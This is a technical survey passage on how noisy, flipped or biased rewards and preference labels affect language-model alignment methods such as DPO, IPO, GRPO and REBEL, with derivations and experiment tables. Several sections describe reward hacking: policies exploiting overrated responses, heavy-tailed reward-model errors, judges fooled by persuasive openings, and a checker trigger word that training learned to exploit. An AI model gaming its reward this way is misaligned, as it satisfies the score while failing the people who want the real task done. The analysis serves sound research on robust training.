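Unlimited data is a strong assumption for language models, which rarely produce the same long response twice. Most responses get only one score, and any error in a stored score is the same on every training pass. If the score is off by e, a policy that fits it exactly multiplies the response's probability ratio by exp(e/beta), ignoring the change in the normalising constant. With beta at 0.1, an error of 0.5 changes the ratio by a factor of 148. If two responses' scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical error in the difference between them is 0.71, which changes the responses' relative probability by a factor of almost 1,200.

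An error that never changes therefore affects training just as a change in the reward would. If a single round of scoring adds 1 to A and subtracts 1 from C, all three scores are 1, and the KL-regularised optimum is the untrained reference. A policy gradient that reuses stored scores has the same problem. Fresh samples reduce the damage because each error influences only a few updates, and shared parameters reduce it by averaging errors over similar responses. A larger beta reduces it directly, since the error enters only as e/beta.

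### Flipped right-or-wrong rewards

Errors in a 0-or-1 reward cannot have mean zero, since a correct answer can only lose credit and a wrong one can only gain it. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, model them as random flips. Let u be the chance that a wrong answer receives a 1 and v the chance that a correct answer receives a 0. The average observed reward is then

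u + (1 − u − v) r.

Suppose a wrong answer is marked correct with probability u and a correct answer is marked wrong with probability v. The expected reward is then u plus the true reward times 1 − u − v. The constant u cancels in losses that compare rewards within pairs or groups, and it doesn't change the expected policy gradient. Reward and beta affect the KL-regularised optimum only through their ratio, so the flips have the same effect as raising beta to beta/(1 − u − v). Symmetric flips of 25% double it. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and beta is 0.5, the optimum has a success rate of 45% with clean rewards and 23% with these flips. If u + v exceeds 1, training favours wrong answers.

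El Mansouri and colleagues measured the flip rates of three public reward models after converting their scores to 0 or 1. The last column gives the result of the formula above.

| Reward model | Task | False positives | False negatives | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 0.020 | 0.392 | 1.7 beta |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | Mathematics | 0.216 | 0.324 | 2.2 beta |
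| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 0.53 | 0.233 | 4.2 beta |

The wrong answers in this test were correct answers with altered numbers or inserted bugs. A model's own mistakes may be harder or easier to spot, so these rates are only a rough guide to what happens in training.

A doubled penalty hardly changes the optimum at the very small betas common in reasoning runs. With beta at 0.001, the clean reward would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(1000) and the noisy reward would multiply them by exp(500), so both put practically all the probability on correct answers. The weaker signal then matters mainly because it slows training and makes each update noisier.

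GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the factor. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the noisy reward gradient equals the clean one times

(1 − u − v) × (standard deviation of true rewards) / (standard deviation of observed rewards).

This product is also the correlation between the true and observed rewards. With 25% symmetric flips, it is 0.5 at a success rate of 50%, 0.33 at 10% and 0.11 at 1%. On hard problems, most observed successes are false, so the division shrinks an already weak signal. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, the group should contribute nothing, but at this flip rate at least one receives a false reward 90% of the time. The resulting updates cancel on average and add only variance.

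They also prove that, over repeated GRPO rounds with a fixed reference, the success rate settles at a lower value with noisy rewards than with clean ones, though still above the reference's. For a reference success rate of 10% and a beta of 1, their recursion settles at 45% with clean rewards and at 24% with 25% of rewards flipped.

Treating these errors as random is convenient but optimistic. A checker that cannot parse an equivalent fraction will reject it every time, and a reward model usually gives the same text the same score. El Mansouri and colleagues cite judges that accept wrong solutions because of a persuasive opening phrase. A policy can learn to produce such phrases during training, and assuming random flips leaves out this effect.

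### Flipped preference labels

With preference pairs, random flips act on the probability of a label. If people truly prefer y1 with probability q and a fraction f of the labels are wrong, the recorded preference is

f + (1 − 2f) q.

When a fraction f = 10% of labels are flipped, a preference probability of 0.99 becomes 0.892. DPO's best margin is the log-odds of the preference probability, so it falls from 4.60 to 2.11. IPO's best margin is linear in the preference probability, and flipping multiplies it by 1 − 2f, here 0.8, whatever the original probability.

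| True preference | DPO, clean | DPO, 10% flips | cDPO, 10% flips | IPO, clean | IPO, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.731 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.881 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 1.07 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.47 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Label noise shrinks the optimal margins of DPO and IPO by about the same proportion when the true preference is weak, but it shrinks DPO's far more when the preference is strong. If a fraction f of the labels is flipped, DPO's optimal margin cannot exceed log((1 − f)/f), or 2.20 for 10% flips, however strong the true preference.

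The flips also make the preferences inconsistent with Bradley–Terry. In the three-response example, the noisy margins for B over A and C over B add up to 1.55, while the noisy margin for C over A is 1.42. No policy can match all three margins, so DPO can only fit them approximately. IPO avoids this problem because the flips shrink every win rate towards one half by the same factor. Its optimum under 10% flips equals its clean optimum with a beta 25% larger. An explicit reward model trained with the logistic loss has the same problem as DPO, and any regression onto its scores reproduces the compressed differences.

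cDPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes a flip rate and softens the labels to match. The table shows its optimum when the assumed rate is correct. On unlimited data this is worse than doing nothing, since softening a label that is already noisy applies the same shrinkage twice. The benefit comes with one label per pair, where DPO's target is infinite and cDPO's is 2.20 in the direction of the label. A wrong label then pulls the margin towards −2.20 instead of minus infinity.

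Suppose the policy's implicit reward is already 5 higher for the better response. DPO weights the pair's gradient by 0.007 if the label is right and by 0.993 if it is wrong. A well-trained policy therefore gets most of its remaining gradient from pairs whose labels contradict its ranking, including the mislabelled ones.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replace the logistic loss with a loss that satisfies l(m) + l(−m) = K for some constant K. Under random flips the average loss becomes

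(1 − f) l(m) + f l(−m) = (1 − 2f) l(m) + fK.

If a loss's values at margins m and −m sum to a constant, randomly flipping a fraction f of the labels only rescales and shifts the expected loss. The minimiser is therefore unchanged for any f below one half, and you don't need to know the flip rate to find it. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(m)) is one example. Its gradient weight is sigma(m) sigma(−m), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.007 at a margin of 5 or −5, whether the label is right or wrong. Correctly labelled pairs that the policy currently ranks badly can thus also get little weight and be slow to learn.

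Although symmetric losses have this invariance, Nishimori and colleagues point out that they recover only the order of the responses, not the size of the reward gaps between them. Whenever q is above one half, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so even with clean labels and complete coverage, its optimum gives C all the probability at every beta. DPO under the same conditions would stop at a margin of 2. The ramp loss, another symmetric loss, is flat beyond a margin of 1, so it does not force margins to diverge. Nishimori and colleagues prove that getting the order right is enough to improve on the reference policy, which is a weaker guarantee than reaching the KL-regularised optimum.

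They also argue that one-sided errors reduce to the symmetric case, because swapping the two responses in a pair swaps the label. This holds for an annotator who favours whichever response comes first, provided the order is random, but not in general for their own example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers. Suppose people truly prefer GPT-4's answer 40% of the time, and annotators who prefer the other answer record a win for GPT-4 in 40% of cases. GPT-4 then wins 64% of the recorded comparisons, and a symmetric loss will rank its answer higher, as will DPO and IPO.

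### Baselines that take exponentials

The constant in OAPL and A*-PO, often called a log-sum-exp baseline, averages exp(r/beta), so zero-mean noise does not cancel there. For Gaussian noise with variance s², the average of exp(e/beta) is exp(s²/(2 beta²)), so with unlimited samples the baseline rises by

s² / (2 beta).

With s at 0.5 and beta at 0.1, noise raises the constant by 1.25. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the correct constant, and the noisy constant is therefore higher than every true reward. The average target is then negative for every response, including the best. The probabilities that would match these average targets sum to exp(−12.5), about four in a million, instead of 1.

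Sakhi and colleagues call this regime unstable. The loss can come close to zero if the trained model meets the low targets on common responses and moves the remaining probability to text that the generating model almost never writes, where errors add little to the loss. In the three-response example with beta at 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.97 raises the constant from 1.027 to 1.5, which gives C too much probability.

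Small groups limit how far the baseline rises, because it cannot exceed the highest observed score. With s at 0.5 and beta at 0.1, the rise is about 0.4 for groups of four and a little over 0.5 for groups of eight. Even so, if four responses to a prompt are equally good, the average target for each is about 2% of its old probability, whereas with a mean baseline it would be no change.

Flipped rewards have a similar effect. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, beta is 0.1 and the group is large, clean rewards give a constant of 0.54 and a target of 0.46 for correct answers. Flipping 25% of the rewards raises the observed success rate to 25.5% and the constant to 0.86, and it lowers the average reward of a correct answer to 0.75. The average target for a correct answer is then −0.11, so training at first pushes the probability of correct answers down, though less strongly than that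 of wrong answers.

QRPO's constant has a milder form of this problem. It is correct for the noisy ranks as a whole, but averaging the noise for each response brings the total probability below one, as averaging over OAPL's groups does.

The separate, larger beta that Ritter and colleagues used in OAPL's baseline also reduces the effect of noise. At their value of 1, the same Gaussian noise raises the baseline by at most 0.125. Sakhi and colleagues propose the group mean minus beta as the baseline, which is linear in the rewards, so zero-mean noise does not shift it on average.

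### When the reward is consistently wrong

Suppose a reward model overrates A by 3, so the scores of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 2. With beta at 1, the KL-regularised optimum now assigns them probabilities of 0.814, 0.066 and 0.120. Its expected score is high, but its expected true reward is 0.31, compared with 0.7 for the untrained reference.

A penalised policy gradient, REBEL, GVPO and RPO all have this policy as their optimum. The squared loss's target of 1 for A over C already has the wrong sign, so a finite target does not help here. Changing the loss but not the optimum cannot prevent reward hacking, although the training path and the stopping point may differ.

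The KL penalty is supposed to limit the harm, and whether it can depends on how often extreme errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as true utility plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential. Under the reference policy, let P(t) be the chance of a score above t. Now build a policy that produces such responses with probability c/t and otherwise imitates the reference. For large t its expected score rises by about c or more, at a KL cost of roughly

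(c/t) log( (c/t) / P(t) ).

If P(t) is 1/t³ and c is 10, the KL divergence from the reference is about 0.15 at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. If P(t) is exp(−t), the divergence stays near 10. So with heavy tails, a policy can score arbitrarily high while staying arbitrarily close to the reference. If the errors cause the heavy tail and true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the reference. The normalising constant is also infinite, so the KL-regularised optimum does not exist. Regression still has a finite target for every pair, but no policy can meet all of them.

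Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimum's true utility grow without bound. Such results require independence. In their counterexample, utility is normally distributed, and the error is large for mediocre responses and zero for very good or very bad ones. Selecting ever higher scores then selects mediocre responses whose scores happen to be too high, and utility returns to its average.

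Kwa and colleagues also tested real reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 Llama-generated texts looked approximately normal. They also searched for adversarial texts, but using the best one 1% of the time would raise the expected score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They conclude that errors in these models are probably light-tailed, and that the overoptimisation others have observed more likely comes from dependence between error and utility. Their search cannot rule out rarer texts with extreme scores. Bounded rewards, such as those of a 0-or-1 checker, avoid the heavy-tail problem but can still have systematic errors.

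### What a different penalty changes

The construction above works because the KL penalty for making a very rare response moderately rare is small. A penalty on the squared probability ratio is far larger. For the same policy with P(t) = 1/t³, the average of (pi/pi_ref)² under the reference is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000, so this penalty grows while the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) generalise this in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* using Rényi divergences, which average higher powers of the ratio. They prove that a fixed bound on the Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, whereas a fixed bound on KL does not.

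Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, derive a similar penalty by a different argument. A reward model learned from the reference policy's responses is accurate on average for those responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error under another policy pi is at most its root-mean-square error under the reference times the square root of the average of (pi/pi_ref)² under the reference. The chi-squared divergence, half the average of (pi/pi_ref − 1)² under the reference, therefore measures how far the reward model can be trusted on the new policy's responses.

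Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one line of DPO. With w for the ratio pi/pi_ref, it replaces beta log w by beta(w + log w) and clips the resulting margin. Its optimum satisfies

r(x,y) = beta( w + log w ) + a constant for the prompt,

which maximises expected reward minus beta times the sum of the KL and chi-squared divergences. For rewards between 0 and R, the largest ratio is of order 1 + R/beta, whereas the KL-regularised optimum can reach exp(R/beta). With R at 1 and beta at 0.05, that is about 21 against 485 million.

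This change to the penalty can be made with either maximisation or regression. Putting w + log w into REBEL's squared loss gives a regression with the same new optimum. When tau is 1, pointwise regression with too low a constant also gives this optimum, as the Lambert-form policy, so it in effect uses a different penalty.

A stronger penalty also costs something when the rewards are right. The table gives expected true rewards in the three-response example.

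| Penalty | Correct scores | A overrated by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained reference | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| KL, beta = 1 | 1.35 | 0.31 |
| KL, beta = 2 | 1.03 | 0.48 |
| KL plus chi-squared, beta = 1 | 1.01 | 0.48 |

Here the chi-squared term has no advantage over doubling beta, because A is already common under the reference. Its advantage appears with rare responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example with a safe response of reward 0.5, which the reference produces half the time, and two rare responses, each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs. One rare response has a true reward of 1, while the other and all remaining responses have a reward of 0. If n is 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response is in the data, and the learned reward may then swap their values. The table shows the optimum for this wrong reward.

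| beta | Safe response, KL | Wrong favourite, KL | Safe response, with chi-squared | Wrong favourite, with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.07 | 44% | 56% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 0.145 | 94% | 3% | 87% | 0.2% |

The KL penalty needs a carefully chosen beta and never gives the safe response more than 94%. With the chi-squared term, a wide range of beta values gives it 99%. KL does not fail completely here, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every beta. They also prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the reference covers well, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a model that can represent the optimum, and pairs sampled from the reference policy.

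Whether a cautious penalty is better depends on how many answers score near the maximum. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, study the same trade-off when a system generates several answers and picks one with a reward model. A KL penalty weights answers by an exponential of the score, and a chi-squared penalty by a linear function of it. In their analysis, the exponential rule does better when high scores are rare, because the more cautious linear rule would waste the few good answers. The linear rule does better when many answers score near the maximum, which they call the heavy-tailed case for bounded rewards. They estimate which case applies to each prompt and adjust the rule accordingly.

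The requirement that pairs come from the reference policy matters in practice, since developers often reuse preference data from other models. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct problems with three responses where this requirement does not hold. In one, the best response appears in most of the comparisons, while a poor response appears once and wins by luck, which would happen 27% of the time if its reward were 1 lower than its opponent's. In this problem, DPO, IPO and SimPO have at least about a 10% chance of falling short of the best available policy by more than 0.15, on rewards between 0 and 1. Chi-squared preference optimisation fails in the same way when beta is at most 1/3. IPO fails despite its finite target, because that target is as large for the lucky win as for any other.

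In the second problem, the starting model is already the best available, and a good response that is rare in the data loses a comparison by chance. Training then makes the model worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least about 10%. This holds for DPO and SimPO at any beta, and for IPO and chi-squared preference optimisation when the penalty coefficient is at most 1. A penalty for moving away from a good starting model slows this damage, but the mistaken label still moves the model in the wrong direction.

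## Experiments with noisy rewards and robust variants

In theory, random reward errors weaken the training signal for both regression and reward maximisation, without clearly favouring either. Few researchers have tested this directly by training models with both kinds of loss on the same corrupted rewards. Most have instead tried to make one method more robust to noise.

### VIMPO and GRPO with a quarter of the rewards flipped

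The closest thing to a direct test is the work of Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*. Their method adds two losses together. The first is a squared error on each response,

L = (1/2) ( s − K − (r − mean r) )²,

where s is the implicit reward and mean r is the mean reward of the group. K is beta times the sum, over the response's tokens, of the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's predictions for the next token. It corrects the constant. In the three-response example with beta at 1, if each response is a single token, the mean reward at the optimum is 1.350 and K is 0.323. The target for A is then 0 − 1.350 + 0.323 = −1.027, which is its implicit reward there.

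The second loss is a PPO-style update, the actor, which gives each token an advantage of

beta log( pi/pi_ref ) − beta KL,

with both terms computed for that token alone. No reward appears in this formula. Rewards affect the actor only through changes that the squared loss has already made to the policy, and Kang and colleagues suggest that this makes VIMPO less sensitive to a false reward than GRPO.

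The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt. In the noisy runs, each right-or-wrong reward was flipped with a probability of 25%. GRPO had no KL penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Run | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, clean, full run | 79.6 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
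| VIMPO, clean, full run | 81.6 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| GRPO, 25% flips, 200 steps | 75.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| VIMPO, 25% flips, 200 steps | 78.2 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 35.9 |

VIMPO led by 3.7 points with noise and by 2.1 without it. However, only the noisy runs stopped at 200 steps, so the drop in scores from clean to noisy runs does not measure the effect of noise, and the wider lead may only mean that VIMPO learns faster early on. There was also just one run of each kind.

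The squared loss is also a doubtful explanation for the result. Beta was 0.0005, so a correct answer with a reward 0.5 above its group's mean would need a log-ratio of about 1,000 to reach its target, ignoring K. If its log-ratio had reached 20, s would be 0.01 and the error would still be almost entirely the reward. On fresh samples, the squared loss then has nearly the same gradient as REINFORCE with a group baseline, apart from the factor beta. At this beta, the main differences between VIMPO and GRPO are VIMPO's actor and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Removing the actor slowed learning in a separate ablation, but the noise test did not include that variant.

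### Repairing GRPO when the flip rates are known

A maximising method can also be corrected directly. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the two flip rates, u for wrong answers and v for correct ones, and replace each observed reward with

(observed reward − u) / (1 − u − v).

With u at 0.1 and v at 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 1.286 and an observed 0 becomes −0.143. A correct answer then receives 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0. The mean is right again, but individual rewards are more spread out than before.

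Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and subtracting the group mean cancels the shift by u, so only the division by 1 − u − v remains. This is equivalent to lowering beta by that factor and raising the learning rate to match. The division exactly undoes the flips' effect on the optimum, but a developer who tuned beta and the learning rate on the noisy rewards might find the same settings without knowing the flip rates. The same division would work in REBEL or GVPO, whose targets are linear in the reward.

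GRPO needs an extra step because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the variance that the flips add, subtract it, and divide by an estimate of the clean standard deviation.

They first flipped correct rewards at known rates while training two small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

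| Flip rates u, v | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.33 | | 65.69 | |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

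The correction helped in every row and also, though unevenly, on the harder MATH benchmark. At flip rates of 0.3 and 0.4, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.24% to 24.87%, and the correction raised it to 31.58%. Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points before correction.

Three of the corrected Llama-3.2-1B runs unexpectedly beat the clean run by 3 to 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also regularises. A poorly tuned clean run or ordinary variation between runs would explain the result at least as well, because a corrected run has, on average, the same reward gradient as a clean run, plus extra variance.

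A more realistic test used public reward models and estimated a single pair of flip rates for all prompts from a fifth of the training problems. Under Dr. GRPO, the four combinations of policy and reward model gained 2.3, 2.3, 4.5 and 6.7 points on GSM8K. The largest gain took Llama-3.2-1B from 52.52% to 59.21%. On APPS, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 9.01% to 10.50% and Llama-3.2-1B from 8.55% to 8.68%.

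One of their ablations suggests how much such numbers vary by chance. They ran GRPO with corrected rewards but divided by the ordinary standard deviation of those rewards, which by their own argument leaves every weight the same as with no correction. Yet accuracy differed from the uncorrected run by 3.7 points with one reward model (72.82% against 76.47%) and by 0.8 with the other. The larger difference looks more like variation between equivalent runs than evidence that correcting the mean alone does harm, which is how they interpret it. Only two of the six gains with real reward models are larger than that difference.

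The uncorrected baseline may also have been weak. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who survey 58 studies of faulty checkers in *Checking the Checkers*, point out that these runs used a fixed number of epochs and a KL penalty but no ratio clipping. Restoring the clipping in a short ablation raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

### Which errors training tolerates

Other experiments on reasoning tasks have produced different results about how harmful noise is, mostly because they inject different kinds. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped the rewards of whole groups of responses while training Qwen3 8B. Flipping a group reverses the sign of every centred reward in it, so flipping a fraction p of groups multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2p.

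| Groups flipped | Remaining signal | Validation reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

Performance thus fell little until most of the reward signal was gone. However, 37 runs are too few to rule out modest harm. At a 20% flip rate, the estimated drop is 0.6 points, but the 95% interval extends to a drop of 2.9. The result also may not carry over to other models or kinds of flip. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, and another in which flipping 10% of individual responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

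*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, its wrong labels were mistakes that the model itself tended to make. Such errors recur whenever the model repeats the mistake, so they do not average out. Scores fell by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. With half the labels wrong, none of the improved algorithms in the study beat GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark at once. A correction based on flip rates failed on such labels even when given the true rates, because it assumes that errors are unrelated to the content of the response.

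Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are even worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic task in which the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python". The final success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A squared loss offers no obvious protection against a trigger that always works, or against any other consistently wrong reward.

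A model can score well after training with noisy rewards without having learned from them. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, against 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The cause is still in dispute. Because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, a run with random rewards would be a useful control in most of them.

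None of these experiments isolates the effect of the loss, and a direct comparison of squared error with a policy gradient at matched noise levels may not exist yet. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compares families of objectives under the same six noise settings, but it does not compare these two losses in language model training. One family, PWLL, kept a clear lead over methods based on inverse propensity scores (a form of importance weighting). A direct comparison would need the same responses, corrupted scores and KL penalty for both losses. It would also need old samples, because on fresh samples the two losses have the same expected gradient up to a constant factor, with or without noise.

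### Distilling reward models trained on skewed preferences

Robust versions of regression mostly address a different problem, which is that the preference data may not represent what people want. Fisch and colleagues start from distilled DPO, their squared loss on reward differences. To allow for a mistaken reward model, they use several and choose the policy that does best in the worst case:

maximise over pi the minimum over i of E_pi[ r_i ] − E_ref[ r_i ] − beta KL(pi || pi_ref).

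Subtracting the reference policy's expected reward makes reward models with different zero points comparable. Suppose one model scores responses A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them at 3, 1 and 2. With beta at 1, the best worst-case policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.178 and 0.322. It keeps A, the response on which the models disagree, at its reference probability and moves probability from B to C, because both models score C 1 point higher than B.

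The practical loss avoids solving this problem directly:

L = ( minimum over i of the distillation loss for r_i ) + gamma KL(pi_ref || pi).

For each batch, the practical loss fits the policy to whichever reward model it already matches best, and the second term pulls the policy back towards the reference. Fisch and colleagues justify this with a theorem that the worst-case solution is the KL-regularised optimum closest to the reference, among those of the reward models in the set. The theorem holds in general only if the set also contains the weighted averages of its reward models. With only the two models in the example, choosing the closest optimum would give the second model's, which answers A 81% of the time and is worse than the untrained reference if the first model is right. The practical loss therefore only approximates worst-case training.

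The main test used summaries of Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model trained on human preferences relabelled all the pairs, so that its scores could be treated as the truth. The training sets each contained 30,000 pairs, selected so that the longer summary won at a chosen rate between 20% and 80%, compared with 61% in the full data. Each method started from the same small PaLM 2 model and used only the skewed set, on which distillation first trained a reward model. The ensemble version used five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.

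When longer summaries were preferred half the time or less, every distillation method achieved significantly higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries were preferred more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model achieved the highest reward. Adding only the KL(pi_ref || pi) term to DPO did not match distillation, so extra regularisation alone does not explain the gain.

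These results favour regression more than NVIDIA's experiments with learned rewards, where DPO on stored pairs did much better. One likely reason is that NVIDIA's policies generated fresh responses, which could include ones that the learned reward model overrated, whereas here the reward model scored a fixed set. Every label in this experiment also agrees with the oracle, so it tests how the methods perform with an unrepresentative selection of correct labels rather than with random labelling errors.

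The advantage over DPO almost disappeared on a dialogue dataset without added bias, where a Gemini model was the judge. The ensemble version won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. The version distilled from a single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

### DRDO and uncertain labels

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, combine the two approaches in a method called DRDO. Its loss for a pair is

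( d − (h_w − h_l) )² − alpha (1 − p)^gamma log( pi(y_w|x) / (1 − pi(y_l|x)) ),

where d is the difference between a reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The second term raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It has most weight when p, the logistic function of the difference in their log-probabilities, is low, which keeps the gradient active on pairs that the policy does not clearly rank.

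The first term is a squared error on reward differences, but it differs from the regression in REBEL and distilled DPO because h_w and h_l come from a separate output layer on the policy model rather than from its log-probabilities. Fitting them changes the model's text only indirectly, through the layers that both outputs share. DRDO also has no reference policy, so its optimum is not the KL-regularised one.

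Nath and colleagues divided summarisation data by how confident the annotators were and how much the two summaries in each pair differed. They treated pairs of similar summaries with low-confidence labels as noisy, rather than injecting errors. They trained Phi-3-Mini on each part and tested it on news articles, using GPT-4o to choose between summaries.

| Training pairs | DRDO's win rate against ensemble distillation (%) | DRDO's win rate against DPO (%) |
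|---|---|---|
| All | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| Confident labels, dissimilar summaries | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| Unconfident labels, similar summaries | 79.0 | 79.8 |

DRDO won by about the same margin in every row. If its advantage came from handling uncertain labels, the lead should be largest in the last row, and it isn't. The size of the lead is also hard to reconcile with another result from the same judge, in which human-written summaries beat DRDO's 52.8% of the time and DPO's 58.5%. Under Bradley–Terry, DRDO should then beat DPO about 56% of the time, not 80%. On AlpacaEval, DRDO's win rates against the two methods were 62.0% and 61.6%.

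In an ablation on 40 prompts, the full loss beat the preference term alone 85% of the time and the reward term alone 90% of the time. The win over the reward term is unsurprising, since that term does not train the policy's word choices directly. The win over the preference term suggests that learning the scores helps, but 40 prompts is a very small sample.

### Protecting REBEL against shifts in the data

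Users may also want something different from the annotators who supplied the training data. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, adapt REBEL to this problem. Instead of the average loss on the training distribution P0, they minimise the worst average over all distributions close to it:

L = maximum, over P within epsilon of P0, of E_P[ ( m − d )² ],

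where m is the margin and d the reward difference, as before. They measure closeness in three ways, each with its own practical algorithm. The KL version weights each pair by the exponential of its loss divided by a temperature tau. The chi-squared version ignores pairs whose loss is below a threshold and weights the others by how far they exceed it. The Wasserstein version, which allows the data points themselves to move, adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the data.

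The first two versions concentrate on the pairs that the policy fits worst. This is sensible if those pairs represent a neglected group of users, but risky if their scores are wrong. Suppose most pairs have an error of 1 and a mis-scored pair has an error of 3, giving squared losses of 1 and 9. With tau at 4, the KL version gives the mis-scored pair exp(2), or about 7.4, times the weight of each other pair. Protecting against a shift in the data can therefore make training more sensitive to reward noise.

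In theory, the protection need not require much more data. With n pairs per round and d policy parameters, Sahu and Wells prove that the squared error in the estimated parameters shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n) for all three versions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the Wasserstein and KL versions, they prove a faster rate of d/n, which matches non-robust training. If d is 100 and n is a million, √(d/n) is 0.01 and d/n is 0.0001. The proofs assume that rewards and the logarithms of unnormalised probabilities are linear in fixed features, and that the sampled pairs vary in every feature direction. The KL bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss, so the KL version could still need more data than non-robust training.

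In their first experiment, Sahu and Wells trained GPT-2 on a reward that gave 10% of its weight to expressing anger and 90% to expressing fear, then changed the mixture at test time. Ordinary REBEL and DPO did steadily worse as the mixture moved away from the one used in training. The chi-squared version was the most stable. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, robust versions of REBEL also did better than ordinary REBEL and DPO on quality measures left out of training.

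The third experiment trained two Llama models on one preference dataset and tested them on another. A "win" in the table means that the policy's implicit reward was higher for the preferred response in a held-out pair.

| Method | Wins, 1B model (%) | Wins, 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| DPO, Wasserstein | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| DPO, KL | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 | 76.9 |
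| REBEL, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3 | 78.0 |

Ordinary REBEL beat ordinary DPO by about 2 points but trailed the KL version of DPO at both sizes. The chi-squared version of REBEL scored 3.0 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary REBEL, so the robust weighting contributed more than the change of loss. The reported margins of error are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, which makes the smaller differences uncertain. The test also measures only how well the policy ranks existing responses, and Razin and colleagues showed that ranking responses well does not guarantee generating good ones.
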